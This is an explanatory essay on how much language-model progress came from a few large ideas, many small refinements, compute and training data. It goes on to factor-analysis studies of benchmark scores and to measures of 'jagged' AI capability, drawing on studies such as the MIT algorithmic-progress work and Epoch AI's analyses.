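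In text, the shared limit could be the method of learning. The transformers and recurrent models in these comparisons all learn to predict the next token by gradient descent, and all of them need enormous amounts of text. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for ten years hears about 73 million, whereas Llama 3.1 405B trained on over 15 trillion tokens, about 200,000 times as many. Olmo Hybrid's 49 percent saving would still leave a ratio of about 100,000.

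Byrnes would expect these architectures to share a limit if the cortex has a better algorithm than this whole family of networks. But the scaling view predicts near-parity equally well, because it holds that the choice of architecture shouldn't matter much once the basic recipe works, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1. An architecture that learned as much from a thousandth of the text would be evidence for Byrnes's view, but none of these designs comes close to that.

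The third explanation is that researchers tuned each rival until it matched the transformer. There is some reason to suspect this. Beck and colleagues took the training recipe for both designs from an earlier xLSTM model, and three of the five work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. Smith and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each training length, but took their Vision Transformer figures from other teams. Researchers are also less likely to publish results for a rival that failed.

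Linear designs also needed a series of small improvements to become competitive. DeltaNet replaced the plain sum in linear attention with the correction, and Gated DeltaNet then added the decay factor. Merrill and colleagues included a further change that doubles one number in the update rule. This lets a new token reverse the sign of what the state holds under its key, instead of only shrinking it, which helps the network track something that switches back and forth, such as whether a light is on after a series of flips.

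But tuning doesn't explain everything. Merrill and colleagues kept nearly all of Olmo 3's settings, which if anything should have favoured the transformer, and Smith and colleagues used an architecture that was already two years old. Transformers have also had far more tuning than any other architecture, including years of work on chips and software to suit them.

If tuning accounts for most of the parity, that supports Hanson's view, because the performance would come from many small refinements rather than one big idea. The refinements to linear attention fit his description well, but there are only a handful, and each improved the same general-purpose layer. They look more like the last steps in working out one idea than like the thousands of separate tools he had in mind.

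## How much progress came from large ideas, small refinements and data

The transformer's rivals needed a handful of refinements to catch up with it. How much of the overall improvement in language models since 2012 came from a few large changes, how much from many small ones, and how much from better training text? To compare these contributions, researchers need a common unit, and most use compute.

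If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 25, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If a second improvement has a gain of 3 and doesn't interfere with the first, their combined gain is 12.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard test texts. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Other researchers have calculated from this a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over the period. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms.

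The estimate is rough. An early version gave a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, which Ho and colleagues widened to 2 to 22 months in the published version. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the statistics assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, and Ho accepted that the criticism might be devastating.

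Even an exact figure for the total gain would not show how many insights were involved. A 22,000-fold gain could come from four or five tenfold improvements or from 55 improvements of 20 percent each.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break down the total by experiment. They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

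| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's work instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different formula in the small network after attention | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
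| A different schedule for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency. The researchers then put back four older components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gave a prediction that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as this "Retro Transformer", but the measured figure was 1.33.

They explained the difference by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the old engine doesn't fit the parts around it, so this test would overstate the modern engine's value. Part of each refinement's apparent value therefore comes from how well it suits the other modern parts.

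The same thing happened when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total gain of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. Almost all of the shortfall came from the refinements to the transformer, whose combined gain was 1.33 instead of the predicted 3.55. Dividing each total by the matching figure for the refinements gives the gain from switching from the LSTM to the 2017 transformer, which is about 6.1 (21.7 / 3.55) using the predicted figures and about 5.9 (7.9 / 1.33) using the measured ones.

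These figures come from curves fitted to many training runs. When the team compared individual runs instead, the refinements gave a 2.7-fold gain and the whole change from the LSTM a 5.9-fold gain, leaving only about 2.2-fold for the architecture. At this tiny scale, it isn't clear that the large idea mattered more than the small ones.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next trained networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters for the transformers and up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They estimated that the loss could never fall below 1.9 and fitted a power law to what remained:

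L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the Retro Transformer. These are nearly equal, so the refinements save about the same fraction of compute at any scale. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

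The exponents also determine how fast the gap widens. To match the loss of an LSTM that uses compute C, a transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Extrapolated to 2017 levels of compute, the curves give an advantage of about 77-fold, not far from the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the same switch.

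These experiments use a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012 and leave out newer variants such as xLSTM, which performs about as well as transformers. The comparison therefore measures how much one generation of design improved on another, but doesn't establish that attention was the only way to achieve that improvement.

### How two changes make up 88 percent

The Chinchilla study's 2022 correction of the 2020 advice on balancing model size and training text also becomes more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimated its value without training models, by assuming that the Chinchilla formula was right and calculating how much compute a builder would have wasted by following the older advice. By their estimate, the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Their formula gives a factor of about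 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³.

The team then extended all the curves to the 2023 level of compute and multiplied the gains together. They included a factor of 2 from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks. The total gain was about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, credit should be split according to how many doublings each one contributes, which is its base-2 logarithm.

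| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The first two rows make up the reported 88 percent. Their product, 352 × 3.7, is about 1,300, or only 39 percent of 3,360, but shares calculated by dividing this way don't add up to 100 percent when the factors multiply.

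The two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the team could reconstruct, but 72 percent of the 14.4 doublings in the 22,000-fold estimate. The unexplained part may be larger still. Halving every eight months produces a 22,000-fold gain in about nine and a half years, but the reconstruction seems to cover about eleven, which at that pace would give a gain of about 93,000-fold.

Even so, this is good evidence for the few-insights view over the many-pieces view. If thousands of small improvements had produced most of the efficiency gain, a study that tested the best-known ones should have found a gain of more than a factor of 2.6. The second row of the table corrects a mistake from two years earlier, so it is hardly an insight about minds. Most of the gain then comes from a single change of architecture.

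But that change improved efficiency by a factor of about 6 at one scale and 352 at another, which supports the scaling view. MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, suggested in a summary of the first version that much apparent progress in algorithms may come from growing compute instead of a stream of new ideas. In the revised paper's example, a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer each year with more compute. The model's efficiency seems to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

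*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the study's earlier figures to calculate how much this matters. The estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold as compute grew, but it would have been 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155-fold gain came from the switch to the transformer.

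### How much the extrapolation can support

The largest networks in the MIT experiments used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. The estimated total gain is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. Changing this difference by 25 percent in either direction, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gave totals from 485 to 35,860, but the two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. Similarly, the revision cut the estimated total by about half, from 6,930 to 3,360, but barely changed their share. The claim that a couple of changes dominate is therefore much safer than any particular total.

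A more serious worry is that the LSTM might do better with better settings. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They note that researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam, AdamW's predecessor, for training transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with careful settings. If something similar is true of the LSTM, some of the transformer's 352 is due to the many people who tuned it.

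The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may also be too low. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grew with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800. Mixture of experts would then account for about a fifth of the doublings, which would bring the number of large changes to three.

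### Why data is missing from these figures

All these gains are measured by loss on a fixed body of text. Better training data hardly affects that loss, because a model usually predicts a given kind of text best after training on the same kind, but it does affect how well the model answers questions or writes code. The MIT team ran no experiments on data. They cited a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while the new collection introduced with it had a claimed factor of 10.

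Forecasters usually split AI progress into compute and "algorithms", which covers everything that growing compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge wants data to be a third category, because he thinks leaving it out hides the main cause of recent progress. According to Epoch AI, he has made the best case that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that matches the abilities people test for, including large amounts of synthetic text generated by other models. Laboratories also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and at least two companies that supply this work have had revenues of around a billion dollars.

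He compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose builders asked specialists to explain their reasoning and wrote it down as rules. Now the specialists provide examples and the model learns from them, which is close to what Hanson expected. Millidge also concludes, in line with Byrnes's view, that if models need so much expert help with each subject, they probably still lack the central learning ability that a general intelligence would have.

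Millidge admitted that he was relying on his experience in the field and had no detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute to see whether the recipes or the data made more difference.

### Crossing recipes with data

Dwarkesh Patel published an experiment of this kind in September 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues cite it as a sign that newer data might matter more than their own figures allow. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose one public model recipe, including the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and one public collection of training text. They then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

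The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe came from OLMo 2, a fully documented open model. The 2025 text was UltraFineWeb, a much larger dataset selected from the whole web using a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

Because the training text varied, the team compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, rather than losses. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain (3.6 doublings) and the newer recipe a 3.7-fold gain (1.9 doublings), so data supplied about two-thirds of the total doublings.

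The two gains can't simply be multiplied. The team also measured the combined change from the 2019 recipe and data to the 2025 recipe and data, and found an improvement of 1.57 times a year. Over six years that comes to about 15 times, which is only slightly better than improving the data alone and well short of the 44 that 12.0 × 3.7 would give. The team thought the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect predicted most of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores need not multiply in compute, and they didn't here or in the MIT experiments.

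The researchers offered several reasons for caution:

- Small models have little room, so they gain more from carefully chosen text than large ones do.
- The tests reward general English knowledge. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, perhaps because few of the questions drew on such material.
- They tuned little besides the learning rate, and a different choice of recipe or text for any year could change the result considerably.
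- Nearly all the collections are selections from the same web crawl. The experiment included no synthetic text and no new material from experts.
- Some recipe changes help only with larger models or longer texts, so a small experiment gives them no credit.

The last point suggests that work on models mattered more than it might seem. The researchers compared a small early model to a sailboat and a modern one to a container ship, which isn't necessarily faster but carries far more cargo and stays upright in rough water. Similarly, many improvements to models let companies train on more text and more chips without the run failing, even if those improvements didn't save compute at a small scale.

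This experiment is the best evidence so far for Hanson's emphasis on content. With the same compute, changing the model's training data improved it more than six years of published changes to how it learned. Extracting, cleaning and selecting web text also looks like the accumulation of small improvements he described. How far this applies to each ability depends on what data that ability needs.

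### Whether careful selection still helps large models

The first caveat on the list is important. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how the benefit of filtering changes as compute grows. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from the web archive Common Crawl and filtered it in five ways, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, with many passes over the same text.

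Unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on the more loosely filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Large models could even learn something useful from documents with their words shuffled. A shuffled sentence about Paris being the capital of France still contains "Paris" and "France" together.

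Mohri and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and used the results to predict when filtering would stop helping on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens. They estimated that training on the unfiltered archive could become better than training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 50,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, so the benefits of filtering are unlikely to disappear soon.

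The paper's title refers to Sutton's essay, and its result fits the pattern he described. Filters contain human judgments about which text is good, and these judgments help until there is enough compute to learn from all the text. This weakens the part of Hanson's case that depends on careful selection, but not the part that depends on the amount of human content, since the models did better with more of it.

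### Byrnes's and Amodei's accounts

Byrnes made his own estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, relying heavily on the MIT study. He thinks the transformer was a very important idea and that all later improvements to the core learning method together amount to perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to mixture of experts, less than 1.5 to the refinements the MIT team tested, and about 2 to newer tricks they didn't test.

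Byrnes checked this against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, whereas nanochat cost $73. Byrnes split the 600-fold saving into four guessed factors: 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for faster software and 8 for better text. Many other sets of guesses would also multiply to 600, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

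A commenter objected that the MIT study had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than forty. They listed techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models and thought that one, the Muon optimiser, was worth about a factor of 2 by itself. A co-author replied that the study covered only the period up to the first half of 2023, and that many of these techniques came later. That is a fair defence, but it also means the study can't rule out a larger contribution from refinements since then.

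Byrnes says he has a stake in the answer because he expects some future algorithm to overtake language models suddenly, which is more plausible if researchers usually get close to the best version of an idea soon after finding it. He thinks the history of the transformer fits this pattern better than the alternative, in which thousands of person-years of refinement add up to orders of magnitude of improvement. He doesn't regard this kind of analogy as very strong evidence either way. He also thinks the algorithm he expects would differ from language models in ways that make a sudden jump even more likely, such as not relying on training data for its abilities.

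Amodei described progress differently in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers". Many are around 1.2, some are around 2, and every once in a while one is around 10. This roughly matches Hanson's power law of insights. About 13 multipliers of 1.2 compound to one of 10, so the small ones contribute more in total if companies find more than 13 of them for each large one. Amodei didn't say how often companies find each size.

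He guessed that the improvements together were worth about a factor of 4 a year, up from the 1.68 that his team had estimated in 2020. Over seven years, the lower rate gives a gain of 38 and the higher rate a gain of more than 16,000. Byrnes suspected double counting. A company might use 60 percent of its chips' capacity, buy many more chips, and find that the larger system runs at only 40 percent. If its engineers then get back to 60 percent, someone might record a gain of 1.5 from better algorithms and also count all the new chips as extra compute, although the company is using its chips exactly as well as before.

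Byrnes acknowledged that he had never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it than he does. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Companies also keep many of their improvements secret, so public studies could miss them.

Byrnes's example about chips also bears on Hanson's view that broad innovations usually need many small ones to work. According to figures collected by the commenter who listed the missing innovations, a 2019 system used about 30 percent of a single chip's capacity, and Llama 3.1 used 38 to 43 percent of the capacity of 16,000 chips in 2024. Keeping the share this high across so many more chips took a great deal of engineering, almost none of which shows up in an efficiency measure. Making the large idea work with so much compute took thousands of small solutions.

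### New abilities that efficiency can't measure

A compute-equivalent gain is undefined if the old method levels off below the new method's performance, because no amount of compute would close the gap. This may be true of some of the most important recent changes. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made possible advanced mathematics and long programming tasks that had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

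Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, though these models need much more compute each time someone uses them. They leave this estimate out of their own total. Amodei also treats reinforcement learning separately, as a change in what companies scale up rather than another multiplier.

Ho's own best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, including gains from training after pretraining, was that efficiency grew about tenfold a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe, as the two designs are fairly similar. He wasn't sure that better data and a few scale-dependent changes were enough to explain such a gain.

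Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also becomes more valuable with scale. Training can only reward successes, so a model that almost never solves a problem has almost nothing to learn from, while a larger pretrained model succeeds more often. If so, reinforcement learning would be, like the transformer, a general idea whose value depends on the compute behind it. Nobody has measured this as the MIT team did for the LSTM, and doing so would be difficult because the result also depends on the choice of tasks and on every earlier stage of training.

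Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the MIT study, doesn't think its results show that better data made all the difference. He thinks many specific changes produced many specific differences in ability, which are hard to count in the same units. That is a good reason not to read the 88 percent as a share of everything that has made AI more capable. It covers only the compute needed to predict text, up to 2023, where one large idea dominates. A fuller count would have to include reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model, and perhaps other changes that no one knows how to convert into FLOP.

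## Whether abilities rise together or unevenly

Language models' abilities should rise together if one large idea and more compute explain most of their progress, and unevenly if progress comes from many separate improvements. Test scores seem to support both predictions. A model that beats its rivals at chemistry questions usually beats them at programming too, but it may still fail a puzzle that most adults find easy. These findings are compatible because the first compares models with each other and the second compares a model with people.

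### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because of a single hidden quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence. Psychologists look for such quantities with a method called factor analysis. Researchers now use this method on AI models, treating each model's test scores like one person's.

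The researcher starts with a table of scores that has one row per model and one column per test. They rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores vary more. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of scores fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

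The simplest explanation of these correlations is that each score has two parts:

x = λf + e

Here x is a model's rescaled score on one test, and f is the model's general score, which is the same for every test. The loading, λ, measures how strongly the test depends on f, and e is everything specific to the test, including luck. If the e terms for different tests are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so a researcher can estimate the loadings from the correlations.

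Suppose chemistry and programming scores have a correlation of 0.72, chemistry and reading 0.63, and programming and reading 0.56. Multiplying the two correlations that involve chemistry and dividing by the third gives the square of chemistry's loading, 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for reading. A test's squared loading is the share of its variation that the general factor accounts for. The shares here are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which average about 65 percent.

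With more tests, no set of loadings matches every pair of tests exactly, so software finds the loadings that fit best. The researcher also has to decide whether one factor is enough. Researchers often check this by running the same analysis on tables of random numbers and keeping only the factors that are larger than the random ones.

### One factor or several

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used tests. A single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every test had a loading above 0.76 on it. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent, so abilities look more closely linked in models than in people.

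Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews two of them. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected with so few models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied 591 models and found a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. They had expected separate abilities like those psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such division fitted the scores.

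Ilić and Gignac thought their factor measured achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. If they are right, the best models are mainly the ones that have learned the most, which is closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's.

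Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even larger general factor, but he had only 19 models with scores on all five of his tests. The table compares these results with Kearns's.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 33% of the variation that tests have in common |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
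| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that tests have in common |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable because Burnell and Kearns left out the variation specific to each test, while Krakauer used a method that treats all variation as common to the tests.

Whether abilities seem to rise together also depends on the choice of tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, scores on a set of visual puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard tests, although the sample was at most ten models. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found in *On the Measure of a Model* that models rank differently on Chollet's ARC puzzles and on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. This is weaker evidence that abilities rise unevenly, since people may vote for a pleasant style.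 A set of tests with more visual puzzles would probably have produced a second factor.

### What a general factor could mean

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. If a mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on 600 of them at random, two tests will share about 360, and their correlation will be 360 / 600, or 0.6. Factor analysis would then report a single factor that accounts for 60 percent of the variation, which is at the top of the human range. A general factor in models' test scores is usually taken to mean that they have one underlying ability, which tests of chemistry and programming both draw on. But this evidence is equally consistent with Hanson's thousands of pieces and Yudkowsky's master trick.

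Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each must be developed separately, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in either world.

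The correlations are also harder to interpret for AI models than for people, because some models have had thousands of times as much compute as others. This alone can produce a general factor. Suppose a company trains five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The models learn chemistry from textbooks and learn to read clocks from labelled photographs, and neither kind of material helps with the other skill. The scores in the table are invented, and the last two columns show how far each score is from a straight-line trend in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points in chemistry and 10 points in reading clocks.

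| Compute | Chemistry score | Clock score | Chemistry, difference from trend | Clocks, difference from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 24 | +2 | −1 |
| 10 | 34 | 37 | −1 | +2 |
| 100 | 48 | 45 | −2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 53 | −1 | −2 |
| 10,000 | 82 | 66 | +2 | +1 |

The correlation between the chemistry and clock scores is 0.99, and a single factor would account for more than 99 percent of the variation. But the scores' differences from the trend with model size have a correlation of exactly 0, so a model that is unusually good at chemistry for its size is no more likely to be unusually good at reading clocks. If the company trained the largest model again without the photographs, it would be just as good at chemistry but would hardly be able to read a clock. No one could have predicted this from the original scores.

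Kearns checked how much of the agreement between real tests comes from model size, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of problem, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as people swap them. The average correlation between two kinds of problem was 0.64. Kearns then fitted curves to predict each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

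Model size explains some of the correlation between abilities, but far from all of it. The rest could come from a general ability, or from other things that help with nearly every task, such as cleaner training text or longer training. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ a great deal in both.

Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. That factor had accounted for 72 percent of the common variation. When the analysis took size into account and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent. However, using the curve without taking size into account gave almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve seems to have split the factor, so this result is weaker evidence about size than the fall from 0.64 to 0.48.

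Release dates cause a similar problem. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories, so a programming test predicts mathematics scores almost as well as another mathematics test does. But Epoch AI also points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between tests that cover a long period. Krakauer adds that the models have learned from much the same web text, and that companies know which tests their models will face and work to improve their scores.

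The most suggestive evidence for separate abilities is a small second factor that Epoch AI found after removing the general one. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but relatively poor at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer use, which did not automatically make its models equally strong in mathematics. Epoch AI treated this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Claude has since become very good at research mathematics, but that fits both worlds, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately.

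A general factor is therefore weak evidence that models have one underlying ability, because nearly every view of intelligence predicts such a factor when some models are much bigger and newer than others. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that the same ingredients improve many abilities at once. The scaling view includes this claim, which could be true even if the abilities themselves are mostly unrelated.

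### Where the word "jagged" comes from

*Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the term "jagged intelligence" to two sources. One was an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues published in September 2023. GPT-4 helped the consultants with many tasks. But the researchers also chose a business problem that looked similar and was beyond the model, and on that problem consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. The researchers called the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged technological frontier".

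In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" on social media to name the strange fact that the best models could solve complex mathematics problems but also get very simple questions wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes Karpathy's explanation that jagged intelligence differs from the human mind because, in people, many kinds of knowledge and problem-solving are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

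If a person is good at one thing, you can often infer that they are good at similar things. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that this inference fails for AI, which is why impressive test scores so often lead people to expect too much. She concludes that whatever models of the world these systems contain, they aren't like ours.

Mitchell's point is compatible with the factor studies, in which a model's score on one test predicts its score on another very well. The scores in those studies predict how a model will rank among other models, whereas Mitchell is talking about people who see a model solve olympiad problems and infer that it can do primary-school arithmetic. That inference relies on knowing which skills go together in people, and a high correlation between test scores across models doesn't make it any safer.

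Karpathy's comparison has a similar problem. A child growing into an adult is more like a series of increasingly large models than a single model, and models' abilities also improve together as they get larger. If psychologists tested toddlers and adults in one group, the general factor would also explain much more than 60 percent of the variance in scores.

### Measuring jaggedness

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a three-step method for measuring how uneven a model's abilities are. They call a model jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. They think this measurement could be used to warn users and regulators where a model is likely to fail.

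1. Choose a set of tasks and find the average score and standard deviation of a group of people on each.
2. Calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average on each task. This is its z-score. To keep extreme results from swamping the others, treat anything beyond a limit, such as 3, as equal to that limit.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. This is the jaggedness index, J:

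J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the model's z-score on task i, and z̄ is the average of its z-scores. A model that is two standard deviations better than people on every task has a J of 0, and so does one that is two standard deviations worse on every task.

Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two versions of Google's Gemini and two tests: the 15-question 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and Chollet's original ARC puzzles.

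| Model | AIME score | z-score | ARC score | z-score | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8) | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

By this measure, Gemini became less jagged, because it improved much more at its weaker task. Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and two tasks are too few to describe a model. The human baselines also differ, since the people who sit the AIME are strong mathematics students and the ARC average comes from ordinary adults. If both tests compared the models with ordinary adults, the models' lead in mathematics would be much larger.

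The index also tends to fall because tests have a maximum score. A perfect AIME score has a z-score of 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain only half a standard deviation on that test, compared with more than two and a half on ARC. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, however good it was at harder mathematics. A fair measure of jaggedness would need tests on which even the best models can't get perfect scores.

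The index also helps explain why a strong general factor is compatible with a jagged profile. In the invented example of chemistry and clocks, suppose that people average 42 in chemistry with a standard deviation of 20, and 86 in reading clocks with a standard deviation of 10. The largest model, which scored 82 and 66, is then two standard deviations above the human average in chemistry and two below it in reading clocks. Its J is 2.0, higher than either Gemini model's. The correlation between the two skills across the five models is still 0.99, because subtracting the human average from each skill's scores and dividing by the human standard deviation doesn't change the correlation. A correlation across models, however high, therefore cannot show that their profile resembles a person's.

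### Some failures and what became of them

The comparison of 9.11 and 9.9 is the simplest example of a jagged failure. Mitchell describes another from a study by Apple researchers, a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but a model that subtracts them gets 185. Several models did much worse on problems when an irrelevant detail like this was added.

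Metz reported a more recent example in April 2026. When Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, they told him to walk.

Metz also wrote that many of the weaknesses that Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone. But a trick question becomes a poor test once it is famous, because people discuss it online and the discussion ends up in the training text of later models. If a new model answers that Weeraman should drive, it may have learned to consider the purpose of a trip, or its training text may have included discussion of Weeraman's question.

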